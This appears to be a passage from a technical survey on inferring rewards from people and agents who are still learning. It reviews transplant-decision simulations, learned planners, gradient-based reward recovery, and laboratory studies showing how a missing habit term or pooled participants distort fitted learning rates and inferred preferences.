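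Hüyük and colleagues took data on real patients and organs from US transplant records and simulated seven kinds of decision-maker. The table gives the total absolute error in the recovered weights, averaged over five runs. Guessing that all the weights are equal gives an error of 0.477.

| True learner | Observer assumes learning is finished | Observer assumes soft policy improvement | Observer estimates beliefs |
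|---|---|---|---|
| Knows ω from the start | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.121 |
| Bayesian, draws weights from its belief | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.149 |
| Bayesian, optimistic | 0.258 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| Bayesian, no exploration | 0.266 | 0.263 | 0.141 |
| Learns ω in one jump halfway | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Moves steadily towards ω | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Learns ω, then forgets it | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.246 |

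Estimating beliefs gave the lowest average error for every learner, but the benefit nearly disappeared for the last learner, which doesn't update by Bayes' rule. A better model of learning can't explain all of the improvement. In the first row, the observer that assumes learning is finished has the right model of the decision-maker, but its average error is twice that of the observer that estimates beliefs. The standard error for the observer that assumes learning is finished is 0.24, so a few bad runs may account for the difference.

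T-REX, which ranks behaviour by time, had errors of 1.4 to 1.5, about three times those of the equal-weights guess. Later decisions don't always produce better outcomes in this problem, because the patients arrive independently of the clinicians' policy. If sicker patients arrive later, outcomes can get worse while decisions improve.

The second version of the method drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that the learner's beliefs drift by small random steps. It also drops the assumption that rewards are linear with normal noise. When the learner acquired the weights in one jump, this version estimated the learner's beliefs with an error of 0.150, compared with 0.234 for the Bayesian version and 0.238 for the equal-weights guess. But it doesn't recover the true reward, because without an update rule nothing connects the learner's beliefs to the rewards that shaped them.

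Hüyük and colleagues also gave the learners rewards that depended on the squares of three features, while the observer assumed the unsquared features. One of their two versions estimated beliefs most accurately for every learner except the one that knew the weights from the start. But for the steadily improving learner, the Bayesian version's error was 0.378, higher than the 0.332 from guessing equal weights. For this test, they report only errors in beliefs, not in rewards.

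Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to 2,500 real transplant decisions. The estimated importance of two blood measurements, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), rose after 2002, when a scoring system that relies on them came into use. It fell as exceptions to the score became more common, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method was not given information about these events, so the match supports its account of how decisions changed. The match is weaker evidence that clinicians were learning, because clinicians who only followed new rules would produce the same pattern. They don't claim that the method identifies people's real intentions.

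### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues modeled an agent's planner with a neural network, which is more flexible than Bayes' rule or gradient ascent. The network takes a map of a 14 × 14 grid world and a reward and returns a policy, and its structure imitates ten rounds of a standard planning algorithm. In one version, the observer first trains the network on known rewards, then holds it fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the predicted policies match the agent's.

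They compared both this version and the one that starts near optimal with an almost exact planning algorithm that assumes the agent is optimal. The table gives the share of the maximum reward earned by acting on the inferred reward, for some of the twelve simulated agents.

| Agent | Exact planner, assumed optimal | Network, known rewards | Network, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
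| Optimal with softmax noise | 8.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Impatient, with softmax noise | 47.7% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, with softmax noise | 8.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

The impatient agent gives too much weight to immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that it will do so again later. The overconfident agent overestimates the chance that its moves will succeed.

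The exact planner beat both networks by about ten percentage points when its assumption was right, but it became almost useless when noise was added to the agent's choices. Shah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost by using a network outweighs the benefit of learning an agent's biases. The networks did better on average, but mainly because the exact planner didn't allow for noise. An exact planner with a fitted temperature might have done better than either network, but they didn't test one.

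The same approach could work for learners if the network also took the learner's history as input. Training on known rewards would then require whole learning trajectories, and each person can learn a given task from scratch only once. The other approach could start from an efficient learning rule instead of near-optimal behaviour. Both approaches would assume that the learner uses the same rule in every task, just as Shah and colleagues assume a constant planner. Even if the rule is constant, the learner's starting beliefs will differ between tasks, so the observer would have to estimate them again for each task. The results for the exact planner suggest that a simple rule with a few fitted parameters could beat a network when the rule is nearly right, but do much worse when it isn't.

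### Recovering a whole return function from gradient steps

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) fixes the learning rule and leaves the reward flexible, whereas Shah and colleagues use a flexible model of the agent. Many learners perform noisy gradient ascent on the same expected return R(θ), each from a random starting point and with unknown step size η. The observer sees their successive parameters θ and estimates R without assuming a set of features.

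The observer keeps a point z of its own in the space of policy parameters. In the simplest version, each time a learner takes a step, the observer updates

z ← z + μ · K · (η/μ)g / (2π(z)) + √μ · n.

Here g is the learner's noisy gradient, μ is the observer's step size, n is fresh random noise, and π is the density of the learners' starting points. The kernel K is large when the learner is close to z and nearly zero when it is far away, so only nearby steps count. The observer can't compute g without knowing η, but it only needs (η/μ)g, which is the change in the learner's parameters divided by μ.

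In this approach, called Langevin dynamics, the noise keeps z from settling at a peak of R, so z keeps revisiting regions of high return. For small steps and a narrow kernel, the long-run density of z is proportional to exp((η/μ)R). The logarithm of how often z visits each region therefore gives R, up to an added constant and the unknown factor η/μ.

The observer must see the learners' parameters, not just their actions, and must be right that the learners follow the gradient. The observer must also know the density of starting points. A second version, meant for problems with many parameters, removes this last requirement by averaging many gradients, weighted by how close they are to z. The observer doesn't need to know the step size or the environment's transition probabilities. Step sizes may differ between learners, as long as they vary independently around a common average.

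That last condition excludes a step size that depends on the learner's current policy. Suppose a valley separates two good policies, and the return rises by 1 towards the left one and by 1.5 towards the right one. If learners take half-sized steps on the right side, the observer infers a rise of 0.75 there and wrongly judges the left policy to be better. This is the same mistake as in the driver example, but across policies instead of days.

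The method also recovers only R(θ), the total return of each policy in the environment where the learners trained, rather than a reward for each state and action. R(θ) doesn't show how those policies would do if the environment changed.

### What each remedy identifies

For the value learner with unknown η, β and ρ, the main remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it can identify | What stays uncertain |
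|---|---|---|
| Calibration on known rewards | η and β, and from them ρ in a new task | Whether η and β stay the same in the new task |
| Varied environments | η and βρ separately | β and ρ separately |
| Interventions | η and βρ, from chosen outcomes | β and ρ separately |
| Averaging over candidate rules | Which rules predict choices best | The reward, if rules that fit equally well disagree |

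**Calibration** is the only one of these that determines the scale. Suppose someone's choices between cash prizes imply that βρ is 2 per euro. Taking a euro as the unit of value makes β equal to 2. If their later choices between films give a βρ of 3 for a thriller, and β is still 2, the thriller is worth 1.50 euros to them. If β is 4 when they choose films, the thriller is worth only 0.75 euros.

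β is likely to change between settings. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often treat random-looking choices as deterministic responses to information that the observer lacks. On this reading, β depends partly on how much information the observer lacks, which can differ between choosing cash prizes and choosing films. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) recommends fitting β separately for each kind of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. In its simulations and user study, fitting β to human data improved the inferred rewards, even when people departed systematically from softmax choice.

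The same paper found that overestimating β can severely damage reward inference. An observer that compares rewards of fixed size can't compensate by rescaling them, so it becomes too confident. Suppose it is deciding whether a viewer prefers thrillers or comedies, with a reward difference of 1 in either case, and the viewer picks a comedy. If the true β is 1, this choice should multiply the odds in favour of comedies by 2.7, but an observer that assumes β = 5 multiplies them by 148.

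**Varied environments** help if they show the learner's choices both settling and changing. When an option pays a coin every time, the learner's U approaches βρ. When the payments stop, U shrinks by a fraction η with each further try. After a long paid period, a learner with η = 0.1 and βρ = 3 still chooses the option 85% of the time after five unpaid tries, while one with η = 0.3 and βρ = 1 chooses it 54% of the time. How often the learner chooses the option before the payments stop identifies βρ, and how quickly that rate then falls identifies η.

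With **interventions**, the observer doesn't have to wait for such a change. Suppose U is 1. If an unpaid try lowers it to 0.9, then η is 0.1. If a payment of one coin from the same starting point would raise it to 1.2, then βρ is 3. These changes are hard to measure, since a fall from 1 to 0.9 lowers the choice probability by only two percentage points. Detecting that at two standard errors would take nearly 2,000 choices, all made without feedback so that the learner doesn't learn from them. Larger or repeated surprises would require fewer choices.

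**Averaging over candidate rules** makes the observer's uncertainty explicit but can't remove it. In the original driver example, a constant learning rate implies a lane weight of 0.75 and a rate that halves implies 1.5, relative to a braking weight of 1. Both rules fit the two days perfectly, so the data don't change the probabilities the observer gave them. With equal probabilities, the average lane weight is 1.125 and lane keeping ranks first. If the observer initially gives the constant rate a probability of 80%, the average is 0.9 and braking ranks first. Wednesday's braking session would rule out the constant rate. But if the true rule isn't on the list, more data will favour the listed rule that predicts best, which may still imply the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues suggest learning the prior probabilities of different planners from many tasks, which would again require known rewards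 or an assumption to replace them.

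## Human choice experiments: errors from fitting the wrong learning model

An observer that averages over a list of learning rules still depends on which rules are listed, and nobody knows which ones to list for people. Psychologists and economists have long faced this problem when fitting learning models to people's choices in the laboratory. In these experiments, the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every payoff a participant receives, so if a fitted model gets someone's learning wrong, the error can't come from not knowing the payoffs. The experimenter still has to assume that participants want the payoffs, but can then study how a wrong learning rule affects the other estimates.

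### Testing a fitting method on simulated people

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe two checks that researchers should run before they interpret a fitted model. One, parameter recovery, tests whether the fitting method finds the true parameter values when the model is correct. The researcher simulates participants with known learning rates and temperatures, fits the model to their choices, and compares the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins did this for a value learner with softmax choice and two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, simulating 1,000 participants who made 1,000 choices each. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones, and best when the softmax parameter β was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate η was harder to recover too.

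Wilson and Collins stress that this is a best case, since the mind is probably much more complex than any model a researcher could fit to it.

Model recovery tests whether the researcher can pick the right rule from a list. The researcher simulates participants with every rule, fits every rule to each simulated participant, and counts how often the rule that generated the data fits best. Wilson and Collins used five rules: random choice, noisy win-stay-lose-shift, value learning, a rule that tends to repeat recent choices regardless of payoff, and a combination of the last two. When choices were noisy, the combined rule was the best fit to its own data only 30% of the time, even with 1,000 choices per participant. The comparison penalises extra parameters, so a simpler rule often scores better. Raising every β by 1, which makes choices less noisy, made the rules much easier to tell apart.

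A researcher with real data needs to know how likely the best-fitting rule is to be the true one. Assuming all five rules are equally common, that probability was 97% when the combined rule fitted best but only 54% when random choice did.

Leaving a minor feature of behaviour out of a model can make its other parameter estimates less accurate. Wilson and Collins simulated a value learner with a bias towards the option on the left, then fitted models with and without that bias to its choices. The estimates of η and β were much less accurate in the model without the bias.

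The better-fitting rule can also respond to rewards in the wrong way. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated value learner chooses between two options whose payoffs swap partway through. The repeater fits this learner's choices better than win-stay-lose-shift does, because value learners often repeat their choices. But a simulated repeater doesn't respond to the swap, which shows that the model is wrong. An observer that compared only these two rules, using fit alone, would conclude that the learner didn't care about the payoffs.

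### A habit that looks like a bias in learning

People repeat their choices more often than the outcomes would predict, as Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) note in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*. One explanation is perseveration, a habit of repeating choices whatever their outcomes. Another is asymmetric learning, in which people have a higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones, so they also tend to stick with a choice after disappointments.

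The usual model of the habit gives each option a trace C, which starts at zero. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction κ of the way towards 1, and the trace of the other option moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. With two options, the log-odds of repeating the last choice are then

β(Q_c − Q_u) + φ(C_c − C_u),

where c is the option chosen last time, u is the other one and φ is the strength of the habit. With κ = 1, only the most recent choice matters. With a smaller κ, the habit builds up and fades gradually.

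Suppose someone can win or lose one point, starts with both estimates at zero, and has β = 3, η = 0.3, φ = 0.5 and κ = 1. A win raises the chosen option's estimate to 0.3, so the log-odds of repeating the choice are 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. A loss lowers the estimate to −0.3, so the log-odds are −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. A researcher who knows β but leaves out the habit would infer a learning rate of 0.47 from the response to the win and 0.13 from the response to the loss, even though the person's learning rate is 0.3 for both.

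Longer histories can distinguish the two explanations, but this is harder when the habit builds gradually. The table gives the probability that the person repeats a choice after making it once or twice.

| Outcomes so far | Asymmetric learning, no habit | Equal learning, habit from last choice only | Equal learning, gradual habit (φ = 1, κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss | 40% | 40% | 40% |
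| Win, win | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Win, loss | 69% | 56% | 62% |
| Loss, win | 77% | 68% | 73% |
| Loss, loss | 32% | 26% | 31% |

The habit from the last choice differs from asymmetric learning by nearly 14 percentage points after a win and a loss, whereas the gradual habit always differs from it by less than 8 points.

Katahira showed in 2018 that fitting a model without a habit to simulated learners who tend to repeat their choices produces a false asymmetry in learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, replicated this and found the reverse error. They simulated learners with no habit who learned at a rate of 0.5 from good surprises and 0.2 from bad ones. Fitting a model with a single learning rate and a habit term to these learners produced a false habit. When the rates were swapped,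 the fit produced a false tendency to avoid recent choices. Fitting a hybrid model with both a gradual habit and separate learning rates identified the true process in their simulations.

They then fitted the models to the choices of real people in a web experiment, with 143 participants in each of two versions. Participants chose between pairs of symbols, and each choice won or lost 10 points. Each session had four pairs, and each pair appeared 24 times. In one pair, both symbols won half the time. In two pairs, one symbol won 25% of the time and the other 75%. In the last pair, the chances were 17% and 83% and swapped halfway through. One version showed only the outcome of the chosen symbol, and the other showed both outcomes. When people see both, a confirmation bias means learning more from good news about the chosen symbol and bad news about the rejected one.

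Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two older datasets, from Palminteri and colleagues and from Niv and colleagues. The table shows the p-values for asymmetric learning under three models.

| Data | People | No habit in the model | Habit from last choice | Gradual habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web experiment, one outcome shown | 143 | < 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Web experiment, both outcomes shown | 143 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.36 |
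| Palminteri, one outcome shown | 20 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Palminteri, both outcomes shown | 20 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Niv (more learning from bad surprises) | 16 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

In the web experiment, the asymmetry disappeared only when the model included a gradual habit. This non-significant result is more informative than it would be with 20 people because the sample was much larger, and no other model fitted better than the one with a gradual habit and equal learning rates. In Niv and colleagues' data, people learned more from bad surprises than from good ones even when the model included a gradual habit, and the estimated habit was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the habit may have been weaker because the experimenters sometimes forced participants to pick a particular option.

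### Adding the habit doesn't fully solve the problem

Palminteri responded with *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), a larger reanalysis of nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding a gradual habit to the learning model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in all nine combined. Palminteri concludes that the bias is a robust feature of human learning.

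That conclusion relies on the hybrid model separating habit from asymmetry correctly. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, argue that some of the reported biases are fragile. They point out that Sugawara and Katahira tested the hybrid model on one task, with parameter values they chose themselves. Vidal-Perez and colleagues instead fitted a model with a habit and equal learning rates to each participant's real data from ten experiments. They then used the fitted values to simulate 1,001 new datasets per participant. The simulated learners had no asymmetry, but fitting the hybrid model to their choices produced a significant confirmation bias in nearly all ten experiments.

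Part of the error comes from the fitting procedure. Researchers usually give the model a prior that favours values of φ near zero, which prevents a few odd choices from producing extreme estimates. When people have strong habits, this prior makes the habit look weaker than it is, and the remaining repetition gets fitted as asymmetric learning. In a recovery test with this prior, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that the estimates of φ were too low by 0.29 on average, and the difference between the two learning rates was too high by 0.031. They estimated the real difference to be about 0.1 across the ten experiments.

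Without the prior, the false bias was smaller but still present. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated one common task, the bias remained detectable until each learner had made about 7,000 choices, while the experiments they studied usually have 200 to 400. With the prior, it remained detectable until about 100,000 choices. These numbers somewhat exaggerate the practical problem, since they averaged over 4,000 simulated datasets of each size and could detect a very small bias. The bias also shrank quickly as the number of choices grew.

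They propose comparing the bias in the real data with the bias that the hybrid model finds in simulated learners who have a habit but no asymmetry. By this test, the difference between the learning rates was significant in five of the ten experiments, compared with six under the usual method. When they divided the difference by the sum of the two rates, it was significant in four experiments, compared with eight under the usual method. The bias was still highly significant across all ten experiments together, so the evidence favours both a real habit and a real asymmetry. It is much less clear how large either is in any one experiment, and especially in any one person.

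Simpler signs of asymmetry are no more reliable. People sometimes develop a preference between two equally good options, or are slow to switch after the payoffs change. Researchers had taken both patterns as signs of confirmation bias, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that perseveration produces them. A preference for a risky option over a safe one with the same average payoff is better evidence, because perseveration tends to reduce it. In their simulations, however, this preference appeared only when the learning bias was larger than people usually show.

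### Different rules and different people in experimental games

Economists have met similar problems in games where players choose at the same time and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Two common models are reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have earned them high payoffs, and belief learning, in which players form expectations about their opponents and choose the best response. Suppose a player chooses A and earns 2, then sees that B would have earned 5. Reinforcement learning pushes the player towards A, while belief learning favours B.

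This difference can be hard to detect. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated players whose learning rules he knew and tested whether four standard statistical methods could identify the rules. All four had difficulty. His follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, adds that the usual tests have little power to reject a wrong model. Salmon therefore collected a different kind of data, and the results suggested that people change their decision rule as they play. If so, a rule that correctly describes someone's early choices will be wrong for the later ones.

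Another error comes from fitting one set of parameters to a whole group. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) shows that when people differ in their parameters, fitting them together can strongly favour reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias affects both which model fits best and how much weight each kind of learning gets in a combined model.

Differences between people can look like reinforcement. Suppose one person chooses A with probability 80% on every trial and another with probability 20%, and neither is learning. If a researcher pools their choices, the probability of A is 50% overall, 68% after one choice of A, and 76% after two in a row. The earlier choices only help to show which person is choosing, but in a model of a single learner they seem to make A more attractive. A reward inferred from the pooled choices would also be wrong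 for both people. It would value A and B equally, but under softmax choice with temperature τ, one person prefers A by about 1.4τ and the other prefers B by the same amount.

In their survey *Learning and equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cite Salmon's and Wilcox's results among their reasons for leaving out much of the work that fits learning models to experimental data.

Giving each person their own parameters avoids the bias that comes from treating people as identical, but it leaves much less data for each estimate. With a few hundred choices per person, the shortage of data may bias the estimates instead.

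### Whether a learning rate carries over to another task

Calibrating on known rewards could fix the scale of an inferred reward, but only if people learn the same way in the new task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn the same way across tasks in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session, fitted a model to each task and compared the results. The randomness of people's choices carried over between tasks to some extent, but they found no evidence that learning rates did.

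A person's true learning rate may depend on the task. For example, it makes sense to learn faster when payoffs change often and more slowly when they are stable but noisy. But the fitted models may also be responsible for the differences between tasks. The journal's reviewers asked whether the result depended on the exact model used for each task, whether models with other forms of memory would fit two of the tasks better, and how stable the estimates are when the same person repeats the same task. If a fitted η partly measures habit or memory, or changes between sessions, it could fail to carry over to another task even though the person's true learning rate is constant.

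In either case, an observer that reuses a calibrated η in a new task may be using the wrong rate, and will then misjudge the rewards there.

### What the same mistakes would do to an inferred reward

These experiments estimated how people learn from known payoffs. What follows applies their results to an observer that has to infer the reward. This is an inference from the models, not an experimental finding.

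An observer watches the person with β = 3, η = 0.3 and a habit from the last choice. It knows β and η and sees whether the person wins or loses, but it doesn't know how much they care about winning or losing, and it assumes they have no habit. Under that assumption, a first outcome should change the log-odds of repeating the choice by βη = 0.9 times the outcome's value to the person. The true values are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

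| Strength of habit (φ) | Inferred value of a win | Inferred value of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.44 | −1.56 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.11 |

With φ = 1, the observer concludes that the person slightly enjoys losing. The inferred rewards for a win and a loss still differ by 2, because the habit adds the same amount, φ/(βη), to both. This error is harmless if the person must always pick one of the options, but not if they could also do nothing. For example, a film service that made this mistake would conclude that a viewer prefers watching a bad film to watching no film.

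A gradual habit adds an amount that depends on how often the person has chosen each option. Suppose one option wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the person has correctly learned that they are worth 0.5 and −0.5. With β = 3, this difference gives log-odds of 3 in favour of the better option. After a long run of choosing that option, a habit with φ = 1 adds nearly 1 more. An observer that leaves out the habit then overestimates the difference in value by about a third. If the payoffs change and the habit persists, the observer may even rank the options in the wrong order for a while, as it did with the slow learner's old habits.

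In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, participants chose between avatars that reacted positively or negatively to them. The researchers compared models of asymmetric learning, perseveration (a tendency to repeat past choices) and a hybrid of the two, and attributed the pursuit of hard-to-get avatars to perseveration. If people kept choosing avatars that rejected them, an observer whose model left out this tendency might infer that they valued the avatars' approval highly or didn't mind rejection.

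An observer also can't rule out that wins and losses matter differently to the person. Someone who repeats a choice 80% of the time after a win and 40% of the time after a loss may value a win 3.5 times as much as they mind a loss. The experimenters excluded this explanation by treating a point won and a point lost as equal and opposite in value.

What an assistant should do depends on which explanation is right. Suppose someone learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises and 0.5 from bad ones, an asymmetry in the same direction as in Niv and colleagues' data. They repeatedly try a gamble that wins or loses one point with equal probability. Its true average is 0, but their estimate settles around −0.43, so they will usually prefer a sure loss of 0.2. An assistant that assumes equal learning rates may infer that they dislike losses more than they like wins, and help them avoid gambles. If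 they care equally about both, they would be better off taking the gamble, and the assistant would be reinforcing their mistake.

An observer could adapt the test of Vidal-Perez and colleagues to check for such errors. It would first fit the person's choices with a model in which both options are worth the same and a habit explains the repetition. It would then simulate many learners from that model and infer their rewards with its usual method. If it often finds a preference in the simulated learners as large as the one it inferred from the person, the person's choices are weak evidence of a preference. The check covers only the habits and learning biases that the observer thinks to simulate.
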